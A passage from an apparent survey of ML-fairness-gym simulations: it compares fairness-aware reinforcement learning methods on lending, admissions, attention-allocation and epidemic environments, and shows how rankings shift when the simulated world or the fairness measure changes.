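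The two teams also measured the gap differently, one by group averages and the other by whole score distributions. To find out what reversed the result, researchers would need to run simulations that change one of these factors at a time.

### What the lending environment leaves out

The simulated bank has no competitors. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) examines whether fair algorithms at individual firms are enough to make a whole market fair. They might not be. Suppose, hypothetically, that two banks each lend to half of the good borrowers in group A and half of those in group B, so each bank satisfies equal opportunity. In group A the banks choose independently, and 75% of good borrowers get at least one offer. In group B they rely on the same credit record and refuse the same people, so only 50% get an offer. Each bank would look fair in a simulator with one lender. Leaving out other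 lenders can therefore reverse a conclusion about fairness. In other cases it may only exaggerate an effect, since people whom the simulated bank refuses forever might rebuild their scores with a loan from another lender.

Short credit histories could reverse the finding about equal opportunity too. If good borrowers whose scores are low only because they have little credit history are concentrated in group 2, some of the loans that look excessive are good ones. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues partly address this problem with a hidden trait, conscientiousness, which lets two people with the same score differ in how likely they are to repay. But they draw it from the same distribution for both groups, so it cannot represent a group whose scores are systematically too low.

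The bank also charges everyone the same interest rate. If it could charge riskier applicants more, so that a repaid loan earned 1.5 instead of 1, it would break even at a 40% chance of repayment instead of 50%. The max-reward agent would then approve some applicants whom only the equal-opportunity agent approves now, and the difference between the two agents would probably shrink. Only the size of the difference would change, unless the higher payments themselves caused more borrowers to default.

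Income shocks matter most when they hit one group harder than the other. A recession that hit both groups equally would add defaults under either policy, and would probably change the size of the gap more than the ranking of the policies. But if a large employer of group 2 closed, the policy that had lent the most to that group could harm it instead of helping it.

Finally, applicants make no choices. Someone the bank has refused ten times will still apply again if the program draws them. If refused people gave up, as they can in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation, a strict bank might narrow the credit gap among its remaining applicants while group 2 as a whole got less credit. A ranking based on that gap could then favour the policy that did more damage.

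### Attention allocation

In this environment, an agency divides a limited amount of attention among several sites where incidents occur. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024), which uses a customised version, gives rat infestations as an example. The environment generalises the urn model of police patrols from the previous section, and the agency again learns most about the places it visits. Incident rates can change over time, unlike the fixed crime rates in the urn model.

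Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sites start with ten infestations a day each and that the agency has six inspectors, who can each deal with one infestation a day. Each visit lowers a site's rate by 0.1, and a day without visits raises it by 0.1. If all six inspectors go to site A every day, after ten days A's rate has fallen to 4 and B's has risen to 11. On the eleventh day the inspectors find four infestations at A and none at B, where nobody has looked, so the agency's records still show more infestations at A.

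If both rates had stayed at ten, ignoring B would have been unfair but not wasteful, since six inspectors would have found six infestations wherever they went. When the rates respond to visits, the same policy is also inefficient. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* that D'Amour and colleagues' simulations showed "major challenges" for rules of thumb that work well in static settings. Those challenges depend partly on how scarce attention is and how fast the rates change. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) made the task harder, with 30 units of attention for five sites.

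The most serious omission is how attention affects the people who receive it. A visit from a rat inspector is a service, but a police patrol can also be a burden, with more stops and more arrests for minor offences. Giving a neighbourhood plenty of attention could therefore be favourable treatment in one application and unfair treatment in the other. The simulation also doesn't let incidents move between sites. If rats or burglars went next door, concentrating on one site might achieve nothing overall. Leaving out differences in severity is less likely to reverse a result, unless the worst incidents cluster in the neglected places.

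### College admissions

Applicants in this environment can pay to raise their test scores, for instance by taking preparation courses, and the cost differs between groups. The college sees only the resulting score. Researchers measure accuracy, recall and social burden, the average cost that members of a group must pay to get in.

Suppose that students with a true score of 60 or more will succeed, and that students in group A can afford to add up to 20 points while those in group B can afford only 5. If the college sets its cutoff at 60, students in A with true scores as low as 40 can get in by paying for extra points. If it raises the cutoff to 80, it admits the right students from A, but students in B now need a true score of 75, so it rejects those between 60 and 75 who would have succeeded. Separate cutoffs of 80 for A and 65 for B would admit the right students from both groups, but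 many qualified students would still have to pay for extra points.

D'Amour and colleagues found that an agent that knows these costs can learn a rule almost as accurate as the best rule for unmanipulated scores. They also advise practitioners to consider the fairness of such "robust" rules even when they are not deploying one. One plausible reason is that a college may arrive at a similar rule without intending to. In the example, many of the students it admits with a bar of 60 will fail, so a college that updates its bar from last year's results will raise it, which will mainly hurt group B.

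Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues changed this environment to make early decisions matter more for later ones. In their version, each applicant has a limited budget and leaves the pool once admitted. A classifier trained for accuracy admitted all the applicants in group 1 who would have succeeded, but only 53% of such applicants in group 2. Group 2 started with lower true scores as well as smaller budgets, so it is unknown how much of that difference is due to manipulation.

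Both versions assume that preparation raises students' test scores without making them more likely to succeed in college. If courses also teach something useful, a higher bar could increase the number of students who succeed, and a rule that seems only to burden group B might benefit some of its members. That could reverse the finding, provided that group B can afford the courses. Limiting the number of places would mainly increase the harm, since each place a student in A gained by paying for courses would be taken from someone else. If students could apply to several colleges, one college's mistakes would usually matter less, unless all the colleges used the same test.

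### Infectious disease

Atwood and colleagues place people in a network of contacts, where each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected contact passes on the disease with probability τ at each step, so a susceptible person with k infected contacts catches it with probability

1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ.

With τ = 0.25 and three infected contacts, the risk of infection is 58%. Infected people recover with a fixed probability at each step and cannot catch the disease again. The agent observes everyone's health and the whole network. A vaccine makes a susceptible person immune at once.

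Even in a small network, it can be better to wait a step before using the only vaccine. If the first patient has a healthy contact on each side, the disease may spread in only one direction, and a vaccine on the other side would be wasted. Treating people equally also does not necessarily give them equal risk. In a chain of 11 people with a randomly chosen first patient, those in the middle have a higher risk than those at the ends. Atwood and colleagues show that no way of giving out one vaccine before the outbreak, not even a lottery, makes everyone's risk equal. By contrast, a classifier can always satisfy equal opportunity if it uses some randomisation.

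If the agent can wait to see who falls ill first, a policy with equal risks does exist. It leads to more total illness than the best unconstrained policy, but it leaves everyone at least as well off as vaccinating people at random would.

They also ran 1,000 simulations of 20 steps each on a real network, the recorded social ties among 34 members of a karate club. Without vaccines, the club had a total of 58.0 sick days on average. Vaccinating the best-connected members first, one per step, reduced this to between 25.2 and 25.6, depending on how they measured connectedness. The policy also changed who was worst off, from the best-connected members to those with a middling number of connections, who have enough contacts to be at risk but are too far down the queue to get a vaccine early. Their risk was still lower than without vaccines, as was nearly everyone's.

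A learned policy did worse than these simple rules and strongly favoured one of the club's two communities. Atwood and colleagues draw little from this disparity because the policy performed poorly overall. The most important idealisation is probably that the agent knows the whole network. If a health agency has worse contact data for one community, it will miss that community's best-connected members, and the policy could benefit the wrong people. A vaccine that works only 80% of the time would mostly shrink the benefit of every policy. People who stay at home when they are ill would also reduce the spread, and might weaken the case for vaccinating well-connected people first. Atwood and colleagues say that such precise targeting is not currently worthwhile in practice, because networks are uncertain and logistics are difficult.

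### What the program can compute

These simplified simulations give researchers information that no bank has. ML-fairness-gym's metrics can use the full state of the simulated world, including the parts hidden from the agent. The toolkit also lets researchers stop at any step and check what would have happened after a different action, such as approving an applicant the bank refused.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses this kind of access in its simulations of loans, reoffending and school admissions. It tests a version of Yu and colleagues' algorithm that receives the true disparity between the groups, alongside methods that don't. The results for that version show roughly how much fairness is attainable when no outcomes are missing. Comparing them with the other results shows roughly how much fairness the other methods lose because outcomes are missing, which a bank could not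 work out from its own records.

Runs are also repeatable. Atwood and colleagues used the same random seeds, which fix the sequence of chance events, for all three of their measures of connectedness, so that no policy could look better just because it faced milder outbreaks. Researchers can also change one factor at a time. In the lending example, they could double the score penalty for a default while keeping the same starting population and bank. In real credit data, a harsher penalty might coincide with a new scoring formula or a recession, which would make its effect hard to isolate.

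### How the makers say to use it

*Environments*, the toolkit's guide to its simulated worlds, calls them "stylized toy examples" that are not meant to represent their domains realistically, and says that good performance in one is in no way sufficient to certify performance in the real world. A bank could not, for instance, cite a small credit gap in the lending environment as evidence that its own policy is fair. ML-fairness-gym's FAQ also advises against taking the application names too seriously. The lending environment models one feedback loop, which may or may not be important in actual lending, and the FAQ recommends combining results from this environment with real data and field tests.

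The developers also ask users to judge each policy by several metrics, and decided against leaderboards. They recommend publishing a program that reproduces the results, along with the random seeds and the settings of the agent, the environment and the metrics. The conflicting results on equal opportunity show why these details matter, since experiments in "the lending environment" can differ in their payoffs, run lengths and measures of the gap.

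The software has also split into versions. The developers planned to add more environments, but the project's README lists only one later release, a compatibility update, and as of April 2025 they had not changed the code since March 2023. Meanwhile, Gymnasium has succeeded OpenAI Gym. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues and *What Hides behind Unfairness?* both moved their environments to Gymnasium and made other changes, so results reported under the same benchmark name may come from different programs.

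## Learning algorithms compared on the same simulated environments

The max-reward and equal-opportunity agents in the lending experiments follow fixed rules. Researchers have also used these environments to train agents that learn their own policies and to compare ways of making them fair. Most of this work starts from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

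PPO includes no fairness criterion unless someone adds one. It updates the policy using the advantage of each action, which is how much more return the agent expects from that action than on average from the same state. If a bank expects a future profit of 20.0 on average and 20.3 if it approves the current applicant, the advantage of approving is 0.3. PPO then makes the policy slightly more likely to approve such applicants, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

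### Three ways to add fairness

Yu and colleagues change the advantage. Their method, A-PPO, replaces the ordinary advantage A with

β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁),

where Δₜ is the gap in recall between the groups up to step t, ω is the gap that the designer will tolerate, and the βs are weights. The last term applies only while the gap is above ω. Suppose ω is 0.05 and the gap is 0.20. If the bank refuses a good borrower in group 2 and the gap widens to 0.21, the last term subtracts 0.01β₂ from the advantage of refusing. The middle term subtracts 0.15β₁ whatever the bank does, so it gives little guidance about which action is better, and the last term probably does most of the work.

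*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* objects that A-PPO considers only the next change in the gap. A loan that a group 2 borrower repays also makes that person's later loans easier to get, and the penalty leaves this out. The paper's own method, ELBERT-PO, works with totals over the whole run. Each group has an expected "supply" S, which in lending is the number of loans to people who repay, and an expected "demand" D, the number of applicants who would repay. S/D is then the group's recall over the run, and the agent maximises

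profit − α(S₁/D₁ − S₂/D₂)².

PPO handles sums of rewards, but a ratio of two sums is not itself a sum. ELBERT-PO therefore uses the quotient rule from calculus to approximate how an action changes each group's ratio. If a group has expected supply S and expected demand D, an action that adds a to the supply and d to the demand changes the ratio S/D by about a/D − Sd/D². PPO can estimate a and d the same way it estimates the advantage for profit. ELBERT-PO multiplies each group's change by the effect of that group's ratio on the squared gap, adds up the results, and subtracts α times the total from the ordinary advantage.

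For example, suppose both groups have a demand of 100, and supply is 90 in group 1 and 50 in group 2. If α is 100 and demand stays the same, the agent gets a bonus of 0.8 for one more loan to a good borrower in group 2 and a penalty of 0.8 for one in group 1. The agent can therefore close the gap either by lending more to group 2 or by turning away good borrowers in group 1.

The ratio also does not reflect whether demand itself is good or bad, as the paper acknowledges. In the infectious disease environment, the measure is vaccinations per new infection. If two communities have each had five vaccinations, but one has had ten infections and the other five, then five more infections in the healthier community would close the gap. The paper's remedy is to add terms to the objective that control demand directly.

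Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues leave the learning algorithm alone and change what it learns from. Their method, Bisimulator, uses a bisimulation metric, a distance that is small when two states bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. For an applicant i in one group and j in the other, the distance is

d(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| + γW(i, j),

where R is the expected reward under the current policy, γ is the discount factor and W is the Kantorovich distance between the states that are likely to follow, measured with d itself. The difference between the two expected returns can never exceed d. Making d small therefore brings the returns together, which is demographic parity in the reinforcement learning sense.

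Bisimulator pairs applicants from matching quarters of the two groups' score distributions and shrinks the distance between them in two ways. First, it learns a correction to the reward for each group. In the lending environment, the expected profit on a loan is 0.4 at a score of 5 and zero at a score of 3. If the method pairs a group 1 applicant with a score of 5 and a group 2 applicant with a score of 3, adding 0.4 to the reward for lending to group 2 makes the expected rewards equal. The agent will then also lend to group 2 applicants with a score of 2, where the bank's actual expected loss is 0.2.

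Second, it changes how far each group's observed score moves after a repayment or a default. In the experiments, it learned to raise group 2's observed scores more after a repayment and lower them less after a default. The true scores, which determine who repays, still follow the original rules. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then trains on the altered rewards and scores.

The proof that a small distance brings fairness applies to the process with the altered rewards, since that is the process whose distances the method shrinks. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the bank's real dealings with the two groups also become more equal.

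### The lending results

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared the methods in their version of the lending environment, with two groups and 10,000 steps per run. They trained each learning method with 10 random seeds and evaluated it on five runs per seed. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Return | Credit gap | Recall, group 1 | Recall, group 2 | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
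| PPO | 3,869 ± 113 | 3.02 ± 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Equal-opportunity rule | 3,794 ± 100 | 2.71 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| A-PPO | 3,366 ± 433 | 2.31 ± 0.15 | 0.87 ± 0.16 | 0.84 ± 0.17 | 0.06 ± 0.08 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 ± 101 | 2.28 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 ± 54 | 2.24 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

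The three fair learning methods had clearly better results than plain PPO on fairness, with much smaller recall gaps and smaller credit gaps, but the table doesn't establish an order among the three. A-PPO's interval for the return runs from about 2,930 to 3,800 and contains both of the other intervals, as does its interval for the credit gap. ELBERT-PO's recall gap is compatible with zero. The three methods may still differ, but ten trainings of each are too few to tell them apart here. The five runs per seed add less information than they seem to, because they all test the same trained policy.

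A-PPO's wide intervals suggest that some of its training runs went badly. Its small recall gap could hide this, since a bank that refuses nearly everyone in both groups also has a small gap. The separate recall figures for each group show that, on average, A-PPO refused about one good borrower in seven, while ELBERT-PO and Bisimulator refused almost none.

Bisimulator also did not equalise the bank's real profits from the two groups, although it defines fairness as equal returns. Each point of credit score adds 0.2 to the expected profit on a loan. If group 1 has the higher scores throughout, then with a credit gap of 2.24 at the end of the run, the bank still expects to earn about 0.45 more on a loan to group 1. The method did equalise recall, although recall is not part of its formula.

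### How hard is a perfect score?

In this environment, a bank can reach a recall of 1.00 in both groups by approving every application, and it would be hard to do so any other way. Even at the lowest score, 30% of applicants would repay, and the bank cannot tell which ones. To miss almost none of them, it has to approve almost everyone at all but the rarest scores. ELBERT-PO and Bisimulator have therefore probably learned nearly the same policy, which would explain why their returns and credit gaps are so close.

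The bank can afford this policy only because a default costs it no more than a repaid loan earns. Bisimulator earned 3,583 on 10,000 applicants, or about 0.36 each, so about 68% of them must have repaid if it approved everyone. If a default cost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, as in one of Liu and colleagues' settings, the bank would lose about 6,000 by approving the same people. With the published payoffs, Bisimulator's return was only 7% lower than plain PPO's.

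Researchers call this a ceiling effect because a test can no longer rank methods once several of them have the best possible score. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues ran the environment with ten groups, but the test still could not rank ELBERT-PO and Bisimulator. Both had an average recall of 1.00 and a gap of 0.00, and their returns were 3,921 and 3,919. Both also had perfect recall in the variant with a hidden repayment trait.

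A rule that approves everyone belongs in such a table as a baseline. Palit and colleagues used one in Eutopia, their own lending simulator. Under five of their six fairness objectives, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to approve nearly everyone, and they could not distinguish its results from those of the "Always Approve" rule. A lender that approves everyone treats men and women identically, yet men's average wealth grew about ten times as much as women's. Men started out wealthier and applied more often, and each approval encouraged further applications. Eutopia's dynamics differ from those of the lending environment, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over, but it shows that equal recall can be a poor measure of how the groups fare.

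The attention allocation environment is harder to solve with a trivial rule because the agency's attention is limited. Yu and colleagues tested six units of attention first on five sites and then on ten. With ten sites, a hand-written rule that had worked tolerably no longer controlled the incident rates. A-PPO kept them down, and was both fairer and more successful than PPO with a fairness penalty in its reward. In the version with 30 units and five sites, ELBERT-PO had the smallest gap and the highest reward of the methods tested. Because the methods still differed in both fairness and reward, these experiments are better evidence for ranking them than the lending results are.

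### College admissions

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also compared the methods over 1,000 steps in their version of the admissions environment. Social burden is again the average cost of getting in.

| Method | Return | Recall, group 1 | Recall, group 2 | Recall gap | Social burden, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 194 ± 7 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 1.83 ± 0.42 |
| A-PPO | 172 ± 35 | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.74 ± 0.27 | 0.14 ± 0.15 | 1.25 ± 0.11 |
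| ELBERT-PO | 202 ± 11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 1.22 ± 0.02 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 192 ± 7 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.18 ± 0.01 |

Here the intervals for ELBERT-PO and Bisimulator do not overlap on either the recall gap or the social burden, which makes this the best evidence in the paper that Bisimulator is fairer. Bisimulator could also adjust what each group pays to raise its scores, which the other methods could not do, but a version that changed only the rewards did equally well, with a gap of 0.00 and a burden of 1.16. However, ELBERT-PO's gap of 0.08 may partly reflect the choice of α, its weight on fairness, since raising α made the gap smaller in the attention environment.

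The payoffs described for this environment are also hard to reconcile with the results. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues write that the college gains 1 for admitting a student who succeeds, loses 1 for rejecting one who would have succeeded, and otherwise gets nothing. Admitting a student who fails would then carry no penalty, so the college would do best to admit on any single decision. Yet plain PPO rejected 78% of the group 2 applicants who would have succeeded and still earned as much as Bisimulator. Anyone who builds on this table should first check the payoffs in the code.

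### Who ran the comparison

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tuned all the baselines with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings, and found that this improved on the original implementations. They also used the same neural network and PPO settings for all the methods that build on PPO. This is much better than copying old settings into a new environment. Their own method still has some advantage, because people who design a method usually adjust the design while watching its results, and the designers of A-PPO and ELBERT-PO had no chance to do so in this version.

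Results from different teams are hard to combine. In its lending experiment, *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* reports a recall gap of 0.02 for ELBERT-PO, 87.5% lower than plain PPO's and more than 75% lower than A-PPO's. This implies a gap of about 0.16 for plain PPO and more than 0.08 for A-PPO. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues found 0.54 for plain PPO and 0.06 for A-PPO. Plain PPO's gap thus differs far more between the two papers than the fair methods' gaps differ within either.

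Even the ranking by profit differed between the two papers. A-PPO earned more than PPO trained for profit alone in Yu and colleagues' lending experiment, but it earned the least in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' table. Yu and colleagues explain their result by noting that agents that made more loans tended to earn more. But the result is weak evidence that fairness raises profit, because an agent trained only for profit could have made those loans too. If it earned less, either its training didn't find the most profitable policy or it discounted later profits too heavily.

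### Newer results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly change the environment, the measure or both, so their results don't add to the same table. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) uses the lending environment with three sets of starting scores and with repayment probabilities estimated from two real loan data sets. Scores can also drift for reasons unrelated to loans. The paper measures the difference between the groups in the total qualification people gain during a run.

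Their two methods, PPO-C and PPO-Cb, add a penalty on the square of that difference. PPO-Cb also penalises the bank for treating people differently when a loan would benefit them equally. Both methods produced smaller differences than plain PPO and A-PPO. Lear and Zhang call this unsurprising because the other methods were not designed to reduce this measure. The profit results are more informative, since A-PPO struggled to make a profit in one of the three settings, where PPO-Cb made a respectable one.

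*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the task harder by having a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earns and by giving most of the methods only selective labels, meaning that repayment is observed only for approved applicants. The paper's method, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes and keeps approving some uncertain applicants so that its predictions stay accurate. Each agent starts with funds of 1,000, and the results are averages over ten runs of 10,000 steps.

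| Method | Recall gap | Final funds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| A-PPO | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| A-PPO with the true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

A-PPO and ELBERT-PO lost most of their effect because they had to calculate recall from accepted applicants alone. Every accepted applicant who would repay has, by definition, received a loan, so recall is always 100% and the gap always appears to be zero. The agents therefore had no measured gap to correct and mostly optimized for profit.

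This result exposes an assumption in the earlier comparisons, that the number of refused applicants who would have repaid is known. A-PPO's penalty uses this number, which only a simulator can supply, although Yu and colleagues emphasise that A-PPO, unlike the equal-opportunity rule, does not need the true score distributions. ELBERT-PO's measure of demand has the same problem. Bisimulator's formula uses only rewards and scores, so it might be less affected, but the 2026 comparison did not include it.

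Fairness also reduced profit much more here. SELLF's profit was 246, about 60% less than plain PPO's 625, whereas Bisimulator lost only 7% in the easier environment. The ten runs capture random variation in deployment but not in training, so the small difference between SELLF and A-PPO with the true outcomes should not carry much weight. The difference between either of them and ordinary A-PPO is far too large for this limitation to matter.

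As of 2026, the best recall gap in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' two-group lending environment is 0.00, the lowest possible. In the harder version of the task, where some outcomes are missing, the best gap is 0.03, which is the more impressive result.

### Training and testing in the same world

In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' experiments, each agent trained for about 400,000 steps in the same simulated world used to evaluate it, with the same repayment probabilities, score changes and starting distributions. Success under these conditions shows that a method can optimise a stated measure when the dynamics are fixed and it can practise on them at length, an opportunity a bank does not have. It is still an achievement for an algorithm, since plain PPO left a gap of 0.54 after the same amount of practice.

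The comparison also assumes that the fairness measure is appropriate. Yu and colleagues warn that the policy that best minimises their measure may not be the most socially acceptable one, and could be unfair from another point of view. The comparison also does not test how a trained policy performs when borrowers behave differently from those in training. Researchers could begin to test this without new data, for example by training every agent in an environment where a default lowers a borrower's score by one point and evaluating it in one where a default lowers the score by two.

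## What changes when the simulated world or the fairness measure changes

Researchers can test how much a simulation result depends on a particular rule by changing that rule and running the simulation again. They can also keep the simulated world the same and change the fairness measure. Either change can reverse a ranking of lending policies.

### A hidden trait and the price of fairness

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared the same methods in their second lending world, where repayment depends partly on a hidden trait that has the same distribution in both groups. The bank can't see this trait, but it sees each applicant's record of repayments and defaults. The table compares the bank's returns in the two worlds. DQN (deep Q-network), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

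| Method | Return, original world | Return, hidden trait |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 ± 113 | 2,013 ± 70 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 ± 54 | 2,116 ± 52 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 ± 101 | 2,111 ± 43 |
| DQN | 3,849 ± 134 | 2,131 ± 51 |
| Bisimulator with DQN | 3,547 ± 47 | 2,086 ± 44 |

In the original world, adding Bisimulator to PPO lowered the bank's return by 7%. With the hidden trait, it raised the return by 5%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference of 103 is larger than its margin of error of about 87, so the increase is probably real. Adding Bisimulator to DQN lowered the return by 8% in the original world and by 2% with the hidden trait, but the 2% drop is well within the margin of error.

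Plain PPO seems to have missed the most profitable policy. Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO both earned a higher return, but they were probably approving nearly everyone again, which an agent trained only for profit could also have done. Plain DQN, which has no fairness term either, earned as much as the fair methods. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues interpret Bisimulator's higher return differently, as a sign that it copes well with harder problems.

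Comparing the best return with a fairness method to the best return without one is more informative. In the original world, the difference depends on how large a recall gap is acceptable. The equal-opportunity rule earned 3,794, only 2% less than plain PPO and within the margin of error, but it left a recall gap of 0.10. ELBERT-PO nearly closed the gap and earned 6% less than plain PPO. In the world with the hidden trait, even closing the gap completely did not measurably reduce the return. A plausible reason is that the trait makes the credit score a weaker guide to repayment, so the bank saves less by refusing people with low scores. For example, if an applicant's chance of repaying were the average of the old score-based figure and the trait, which averages 0.55, someone with the lowest score would typically have a 43% chance instead of 30%. The bank's expected loss on the loan would then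 fall from 0.40 to 0.15.

A statement such as "fairness costs the lender 7%" should therefore specify the simulated world, the payoffs and the algorithm used for comparison. The fairness results changed less between the two worlds. Plain PPO's recall gap was 0.54 in the original world and 0.60 in the one with the hidden trait, while Bisimulator's was 0.00 in both. The gaps might have changed more if the trait had differed between the groups.

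The result of a comparison can also depend on whether the data are assumed to contain bias. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated ten quarters of lending by banks that approve some applicants they are uncertain about to learn whether they repay. They report that this can improve fairness without reducing utility when the data contain bias. When the data contained no bias, all their methods performed about equally. They see this as reassurance that the methods do no harm, but it also means that a benchmark without bias could not have ranked them.

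Lee and colleagues' utility formula scores a correct refusal the same as a repaid loan, and a wrong refusal the same as a default. Utility is therefore highest when the bank approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, however much a default costs. But a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so lending that doesn't lower utility by this formula could still lose the bank money.

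### Equal at every step, unequal in total

*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example in which two ways of measuring the same decisions lead to opposite conclusions. A bank receives applications from a blue group and a red group in two steps.

| | Blue approvals | Red approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 |
| Step 2 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 100 of 101 (99%) | 1 of 101 (1%) |

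The approval rates are equal at each step, so a measure that sums the gaps across steps gives zero. A measure that divides each group's total approvals by its total applications gives a gap of 98 percentage points.

The step-by-step measure also depends on when an approval happens. If the bank approves one of the 100 red applicants in step 1 instead of the single one in step 2, the red total is still 1 of 101, but the gaps are now −0.01 and 1, and their sum rises from 0 to 0.99. The paper calls this temporal discrimination, because a decision about one person counts for 1/100 of the group's rate when 100 members apply and for all of it when only one does. A bank that wants a good result on this measure has a reason to approve red applicants when few others in their group apply.

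The same thing happened with recall in D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulations. The equal-opportunity agent equalised recall at every step, but the groups' recall over the whole run was unequal. An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible.

| | Good borrowers approved, group 1 | Good borrowers approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
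| Total | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Most of group 2's good borrowers applied in the year when the bank was strict. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A group's total recall is an average of its yearly figures, weighted by how many of its good borrowers applied each year. So equal recall each year guarantees equal recall overall if recall never changes, or if both groups' good borrowers are spread across the years in the same proportions. Lending simulations often meet neither condition, because loans change people's scores and the bank's thresholds move in response.

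The argument for totals is that they count every applicant equally and describe what each group received. But the paper's formal definition discounts later steps, so it does not weight applicants equally. At a discount factor of 0.99, an applicant at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start.

A more serious objection is that totals let a bank offset one injustice with another. Suppose each group has 100 good borrowers a year. In the first year the bank approves all of them in group 1 and none in group 2, and in the second it does the reverse. Total recall is 50% in both groups, but the people refused in the first year gain nothing from loans to others in the second. A step-by-step measure detects this if it squares the yearly gaps in recall or ignores their sign. If it adds them with their signs, as one version criticised in the paper does, they cancel out.

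There may also be a legal reason to judge each step. Lee and colleagues warn that even if a learning system ends up with a better policy for a group, individual decisions it made while exploring may be discriminatory and create liability. But rates at a single step are unreliable when few people apply. In the lending environment, one applicant arrives per step, so one of the two groups has no observed approval rate at that step, and researchers have to pool several steps or use the policy's approval probabilities. A simulation can easily report both totals, which seem better for judging how much credit a group has received, and step-by-step figures, which seem better for judging how the bank treats current applicants.

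### When refused applicants leave

Dankloff and colleagues changed both the simulated world and the fairness measure. Each applicant in their simulation knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. Applicants who could repay leave after two unjust refusals in a row. A refused applicant also leaves if, among the people they know, the bank has been refusing a larger share of their own group than of the other. Applicants whom the bank correctly refuses leave too.

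The bank trains a simple classifier for accuracy, either with no fairness constraint or with one of equal opportunity, demographic parity (equal approval rates), or long-term counterfactual fairness. Long-term counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a later step would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. The table shows the results at the fifth and last step.

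| Constraint | Applicants still applying | Gap between groups in share still applying | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

The last column measures how far the bank's decisions have driven the two groups' outcomes apart over time. The unconstrained bank comes second on this measure and demographic parity comes last, but they swap places when ranked by the gap in who still applies.

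Survivorship bias helps explain the unconstrained bank's good result. When Dankloff and colleagues reran the simulation with everyone staying, long-term unfairness was higher for both the unconstrained bank and the equal opportunity bank. Departures had made these banks look fairer without any improvement in how they treated people. For the demographic parity bank, unfairness was lower from the fourth step on when everyone stayed.

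Long-term counterfactual fairness did best on both measures. Its low score in the last column is unsurprising because the constraint and the measure come from the same earlier work and target nearly the same thing. Its small gap in who still applies is better evidence, since none of the constraints targets that gap.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on invented rules. At every step, the simulation adds 1.0 to the features of one group and only 0.2 to those of the other, whatever the bank decides, so some of the long-term unfairness comes from this built-in advantage and not from the bank. Under every constraint, at least three-quarters of applicants have left by the fifth step, which reflects the leaving rule more than the behavior of real borrowers. Dankloff and colleagues have not yet varied the number of contacts or the mix of groups among them. We also don't know whether demographic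 parity would still do so badly if people left after, say, four refusals instead of two.

### Sweeps over many settings

A sweep runs the simulation under many settings. Changing one assumption at a time leaves most combinations untested, so it is important to check what each sweep tests.

*What Hides behind Unfairness?* used 64 simulated worlds in each of its main experiments, from eight values of one setting combined with eight of another. The paper calls a world's dynamics fair if people in the same state who receive the same decision can expect the same reward and the same next state, whatever their group. If repaying a loan raises the score by 20 points in one group and by 15 in the other, the dynamics are unfair even if the bank treats everyone identically. For rewards, the paper measures the unfairness as

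Σ (E[R | group 1, s, a] − E[R | group 0, s, a]) · P(s, a | group 0),

where R is the reward, s the state and a the action. This is the average difference that group membership alone makes, across the situations in which members of group 0 find themselves.

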